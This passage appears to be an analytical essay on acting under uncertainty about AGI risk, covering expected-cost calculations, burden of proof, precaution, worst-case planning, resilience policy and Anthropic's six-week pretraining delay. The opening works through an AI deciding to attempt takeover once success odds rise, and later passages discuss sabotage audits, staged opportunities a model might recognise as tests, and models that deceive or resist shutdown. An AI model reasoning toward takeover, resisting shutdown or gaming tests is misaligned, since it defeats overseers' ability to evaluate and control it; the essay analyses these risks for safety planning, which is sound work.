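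A stronger system may also have a better chance of taking over. Suppose an AI values continued good behaviour at 20 points, a successful takeover at 1,000 and a failed attempt at 0. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth 10 points on average, so the AI behaves well. With a 10% chance, an attempt is worth 100 points on average, so it tries to take over. Its goals are the same in both cases, so years of good behaviour by weaker versions would not have shown how the stronger one would behave.

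Control may also depend on whether people can judge the work. Kutasov and colleagues were able to improve Claude's answers because they, and other copies of Claude, could tell good advice from bad. Their approach, like Christiano's backflip training, may not extend to work that the judges can't understand.

Not every difference makes control harder. Thorstad points out that the classic examples of AIs learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. A system with broader training is less likely to make that mistake. Anthropic's newer models also behave better in its assessments than Claude 4 did, so behaviour has sometimes improved along with ability.

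Researchers can test parts of the inference by deliberately training models to misbehave. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, which is the easiest kind of saboteur to detect. Repeating the exercise with increasingly capable models would show whether the auditors were keeping up.

Inspecting a model's internal workings could reduce the need to judge it by its behaviour. *I Can See Everything* discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest language models, because each has one main job. The post considers this important progress but cautions that it doesn't mean the field is close to solving the problem. Researchers could also understand what each neuron represents without understanding what the system plans to do.

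If ability grows in small steps, developers can predict how each new model will behave and then test the predictions. Correct predictions across several generations, including some in which new abilities appeared, would be better evidence than good test scores. They still would not cover the first system with a realistic chance of taking over, since no earlier system had that chance. Developers can stage a false opportunity, but the result means little if the system recognizes the test. They can rely less on inferring that system's behavior from earlier results by limiting the money, machines and permissions any one system receives, but this would also limit what it could do for them.

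## Choosing which assumption to act on

Limiting an AI's money, machines and permissions has a downside even if the AI would never have misused them. Whether the limits are worthwhile depends on how bad misuse would be as well as how likely it is, so people can sensibly act on an assumption they think is probably false. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, since most of them will never have a fire.

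Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000. If the chance of disaster is p, the measure saves on average:

½ × p × 1,000 = 500p

This is more than 1 whenever p is above 0.2%. If p is 1%, the disaster is still very unlikely, but the measure saves on average five times what it costs.

Credible estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI run from about 0.1% to 25%. At 0.1%, the measure saves only 0.5 units in expectation and isn't worth buying, while at 25% it saves 125. Someone who can't tell which estimate is right should still buy it. Giving the higher estimate even a 0.4% chance of being right raises their overall probability of catastrophe to about 0.2%, which is roughly enough to justify the purchase.

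A stricter measure that costs 80 and removes nine-tenths of the chance is harder to justify. It beats doing nothing when p is above about 9%, but it beats the cheap measure only when p is above about 20%. She can justify the cheap measure without settling the experts' argument, but to put p above 20% she would have to be almost 80% sure that the 25% estimate is the right one.

Both results also assume that the measures work. If the cheap one removed only a hundredth of the chance of disaster, it would be worth buying only when p was above 10%. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official learns little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether any particular action would change it, and they want forecasters to estimate what would happen under different policies. A commenter on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of astronomers who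 assume that we would deflect any dangerous asteroid. They would report a risk near zero, and somebody might conclude that we needn't deflect asteroids.

Acting on an assumption can also help make it true. Chipmakers planned around Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Similarly, an AI company that assumes its rivals will race has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry too.

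### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is too weak to convince anyone. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a software company can usually sell a program until somebody shows that it does harm. The evidence about AGI is weak for every position, so whoever bears the burden will usually lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. In their essay on risk probabilities, they examine why forecasters might overestimate the danger but not why they might underestimate it, because people use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. But a low estimate can also do harm if a company uses it to justify exposing the public to a risk that nobody agreed to. A reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would backfire also pointed out that good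 policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this but expects the judgments to be contested, because nobody can yet assess the risks well. A rule requiring developers to prove that an AGI is safe would in effect ban it for now, because nobody knows how to prove that, while one requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous would in effect allow it.

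A better standard is to compare how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If wrongly allowing a system does 1,000 units of harm and wrongly blocking it does 10, a regulator should block it once the chance of disaster is above about 1% (10/1,010). If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. Requiring companies to report accidents does less harm if it turns out to be unnecessary than banning their products does, so it makes sense to demand much less evidence for it.

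### Precaution

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a mild form of the precautionary principle, and the expected-cost calculation satisfies it. Under stronger forms, nobody may do anything that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe.

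The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle condemns every option, including the precaution itself. If a government closes nuclear power stations to prevent accidents, people may burn more coal and die from the smoke. If a regulator holds back a drug because of possible side effects, patients go without treatment. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

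The objection applies to AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up such cures. A halt would therefore lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented, and it might let a less careful developer build AGI first. Shah and colleagues add that rules can cost a lot and achieve nothing. For example, airline deregulation in the United States helped the economy without making flying more dangerous.

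Precaution can still be worthwhile, but someone has to compare its benefits with its harms. Suppose AGI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as the work done in that year lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.13 percentage points. Sunstein's own proposal is a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments would take special care to avoid the worst outcome, while still considering the downsides of the precautions.

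### Assuming the worst

In a 2021 account of his research method, Paul Christiano wrote that he looks for ways of training AI that would work even in the worst case. He proposes a method, then tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces a dangerously misaligned system. If he finds one, he treats the method as broken and looks for another, without waiting to see whether the failure would happen in practice. He can do this before anybody has built the system.

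Buck Shlegeris, who later became head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out the same year that people make worst-case assumptions for several different reasons. One of the best is that they face an adversary. A burglar who tries every window will get in through the weakest, so the average strength of the windows is irrelevant. Shlegeris and his colleagues have since tested safeguards by assuming that the AI is trying to get around them and having people choose its strategy. Shah and colleagues likewise plan to treat an AI as an untrusted insider. When they test safeguards against misuse, they would give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try much harder than the testers.

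Worst-case assumptions need a limit, because no safeguard would stop an AI that could do anything. An engineer can instead assume the worst behaviour that a system's measured abilities allow. She also has to consider how these assumptions combine. Suppose a design assumes six independent problems, each at a severity that has a one-in-ten chance of being reached. The chance that all six are that severe at once is one in a million. Protecting against that combination may be sensible if failure would kill everyone and the protection takes few resources, and wasteful otherwise.

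Worst-case assumptions are useful for finding out whether a safeguard can fail, but less useful for choosing whether to spend money on AI or on pandemics, since both have a terrible worst case.

### Planning for the worlds where work matters most

A researcher might reasonably plan for an unlikely future because she could achieve more in it. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If it does, a year of her work on quick safety measures would lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, because few other people would have had time to help. If it arrives later, a year on slower methods would lower the chance by only 0.1 points. On average, the quick measures would lower it by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points and the slower methods by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so she should work on the quick ones. Shah and colleagues focus on measures that developers could add quickly, which fits this reasoning.

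Making convenient assumptions repeatedly is dangerous. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that people who think their situation is desperate tend to assume whatever would give their plan a chance, then do so again at the next obstacle, until they are planning for a world they don't live in. If the researcher's quick measures also work only if her company adopts them (30%) and its rivals copy them (30%), their average value falls to 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.018 points. That is less than a quarter of the value of the slower work, which becomes the better choice. She can guard against making too many such assumptions by writing each one down and multiplying their probabilities.

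Some campaigners consider such calculations irrelevant. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which wants an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, argues that a plan that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too fragile to be worth working on. This is fair if the dispute is over whether AGI is three or five years away. But if AGI is 75 years away, a pause that starts now could delay useful technology for decades, so even this plan depends on an assumption about when AGI will arrive.

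### Acting before the evidence is in

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm, and fixing what goes wrong. The evidence dilemma is that this approach fails if humanity can't recover from the first serious harm, but safeguards adopted before any harm appears rely on limited evidence, so they are more likely to be useless or harmful.

Sometimes people can get more evidence before they act. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the question. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, because research might show that the true risk is zero. But the astronomers had seven years, and observing an asteroid doesn't bring it closer,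 whereas some of the evidence about advanced AI will come only from building it.

DeepMind responds to the dilemma by sorting risks according to whether researchers can foresee how the necessary abilities would arise. It works on the foreseeable risks now and defers the rest until there is more evidence, which may show that the worry was unfounded or suggest a better remedy. The foreseeable risks include deception by systems as able as the top 1% of skilled adults, and misuse of those systems. The deferred risks include superintelligence, systems that edit their own internal settings, and "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns new concepts while working.

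Deferring work on a risk is safe only if the risk becomes foreseeable well before it arrives, which is why the rule depends on approximate continuity. Safety research also has to keep up with capability research. Suppose researchers can foresee a danger four years ahead and need three years to prepare for it. If AI makes capability research four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, they will have one year of warning but need a year and a half to prepare. Shah and colleagues say they can't predict which kind of research AI will speed up more in the long run.

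Shah and colleagues' treatment of goal drift shows why deferred risks need regular review. They set the risk aside in April 2025 partly because AI was much worse than people at picking up new skills on the spot, and they cited the ARC-AGI benchmark as a test of that ability. They also said that researchers should keep monitoring the ability so as to notice when goal drift became plausible. With some extra software, GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on a later version of the benchmark. That result is a good reason to check whether goal drift has become plausible, though one score doesn't show that it is near.

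### Policies that do tolerably under many assumptions

A government that doesn't trust any of the probabilities can look for a policy that would never be very wrong. For the cheap and strict measures from the earlier example, the average total cost, including the remaining risk of disaster, is:

| Choice | If the chance of disaster is 0.1% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 250 |
| Cheap measure | 1.5 | 126 |
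| Strict measure | 80.1 | 105 |

The cheap measure is never the best choice, but at worst it costs 21 more than the best one. Doing nothing could cost up to 145 more than the best choice, and the strict measure up to 79 more. We can make this comparison without judging which estimate is more likely, but the result depends on which estimates we include. If we added an estimate of 60%, the cheap measure could cost 161 more than the strict one, which would then be the safer choice.

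Sarma and colleagues recommend this general approach. They accept that being unprepared for AGI could be disastrous, but warn that this argument could be used to justify almost any amount of spending on precaution. The downsides of too much precaution are also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. They therefore favour investments that would be useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate.

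For other policies, the right time to act depends on the evidence. Before companies release AI systems, security measures should respond to what those systems demonstrably can do. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the unemployment and retraining programmes in advance, because that takes years. If AGI arrives within a few years, many of these preparations won't be ready, so Sarma and colleagues advise starting at once with whatever can be done quickly.

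They also suggest that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first condition has arguably been met, since the operating system that Fable 5.2 and its agents produced would presumably have taken a human programmer much longer than a few weeks. The second is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks that staff give them, but that isn't the same as automating nearly half of the research.

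Ambiguities like these are one reason Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. They note that AI has already passed several milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and that none changed policy much. But a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could commit to holding a review within a fixed time after the event, without committing to the result.

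The legal research institute LawAI calls a similar approach "optionality". LawAI explicitly assumes, among other things, that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. Someone who rejects the first assumption would have less reason to keep options open.

### Resilience and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier technologies, and they mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Much of this preparation would be useful whatever AI becomes. Their examples include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government, setting up early warning systems, and protecting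 whistleblowers.

"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. It argues that the knowledge is already too widespread for this to work, and that the attempt would concentrate power and create single points of failure. It instead favours promoting competition and open models, which it argues would help people defend themselves.

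"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so its advice to support them fails its own test of robustness. The paper recommends going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so governments could change course only for later models. Nonproliferation fails the same test, because it could do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Choosing between the two policies requires judging whether superintelligence or ordinary technology is more likely, or which mistake would be worse.

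Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that change will be gradual, partly because of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. They also point to strong safety limits on high-stakes uses, such as the rules for medical devices. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a hugely influential website had just released an untested update. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a website is not a medical device. The objection is stronger for AI companies' own research, where agents can do consequential work before any outside regulator has approved them.

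Another critic accepts much of the policy but not the reasoning. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI is not normal just because its effects are gradual at first, and that because it is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defensive uses. People with opposite beliefs about AI can therefore agree on what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering a writer who agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far, but thought the dangers from hacking and biology justified restricting what companies may release. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes its description of "extraordinary" interventions as ones that tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened yet, limit the freedom of people who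 aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

These are real drawbacks, but protection against a harm that can happen only once has to be in place beforehand. Resilience also has a practical problem, since a policy protects nobody until it is funded, and Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### Anthropic's six weeks

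On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

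Anthropic was acting on the assumption that its next model would need better safeguards than the company had. No accident had shown this yet, but the company had other evidence. In September Amodei had written that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. After reviewing the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

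Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require at first, would delay it by about two months.

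But Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. If its defences against theft are much stronger in January, the six-week pause will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

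The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blogger believes there was a real delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The financial cost may have been small, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

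Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow down, but they make different assumptions about how much time safety requires. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without the United States losing the race.

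### Pascal's mugging

Reasoning by expected loss can go badly wrong when the possible loss is enormous. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007, a stranger demands money and threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people if we refuse. Suppose he asks for $10 and we give his threat a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. If he threatens a thousand trillion people, paying saves a thousand lives on average, and he can name a bigger number if we still hesitate.

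Pascal's wager is the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. It relies on an infinite reward. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about AI to the wager, because people who count everyone who might ever live can treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss. Pascal's mugging, a later thought experiment, shows that a tiny chance can also determine a decision when the stakes are finite but large enough.

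Ignoring all very small probabilities goes too far. The chance of dying on a short car journey is one in several million, yet it is still sensible to wear a seat belt. A fixed cut-off also lets people dismiss a risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the cut-off, even though a thousand separate one-in-a-million dangers add up to about 0.1%.

A better response is to ask what supports the probability. The mugger's evidence doesn't improve when he names a larger number, so our credence should fall as his claim grows. Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this. If very many people's lives depend on one person's choice, hardly anyone can be in that person's position, so we are very unlikely to be. We also have no reason to think paying makes the deaths less likely. For all we know, some other magician will kill just as many people if we pay. Drivers, by contrast, have accident records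 and good evidence that seat belts help.

AGI differs from such cases in how probable the harm is. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. There is also evidence to argue about, including tests in which existing models deceive people or resist shutdown.

The case for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people either. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss among people alive today is eight million lives. A $10 billion programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 80,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. American regulators commonly accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved. If the risk were one in a million, the same programme would cost $125 million per life and would not be worth funding by that standard.

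The hundredth is the weakest number in this calculation, because nobody has shown that $10 billion would reduce the risk by that much. Some programmes could increase the risk, for example by helping developers build more capable systems sooner. If we have no evidence that a programme is more likely to help than to harm, the eight billion lives at stake are no reason to pay for it, just as the size of the mugger's threat is no reason to hand over $10.
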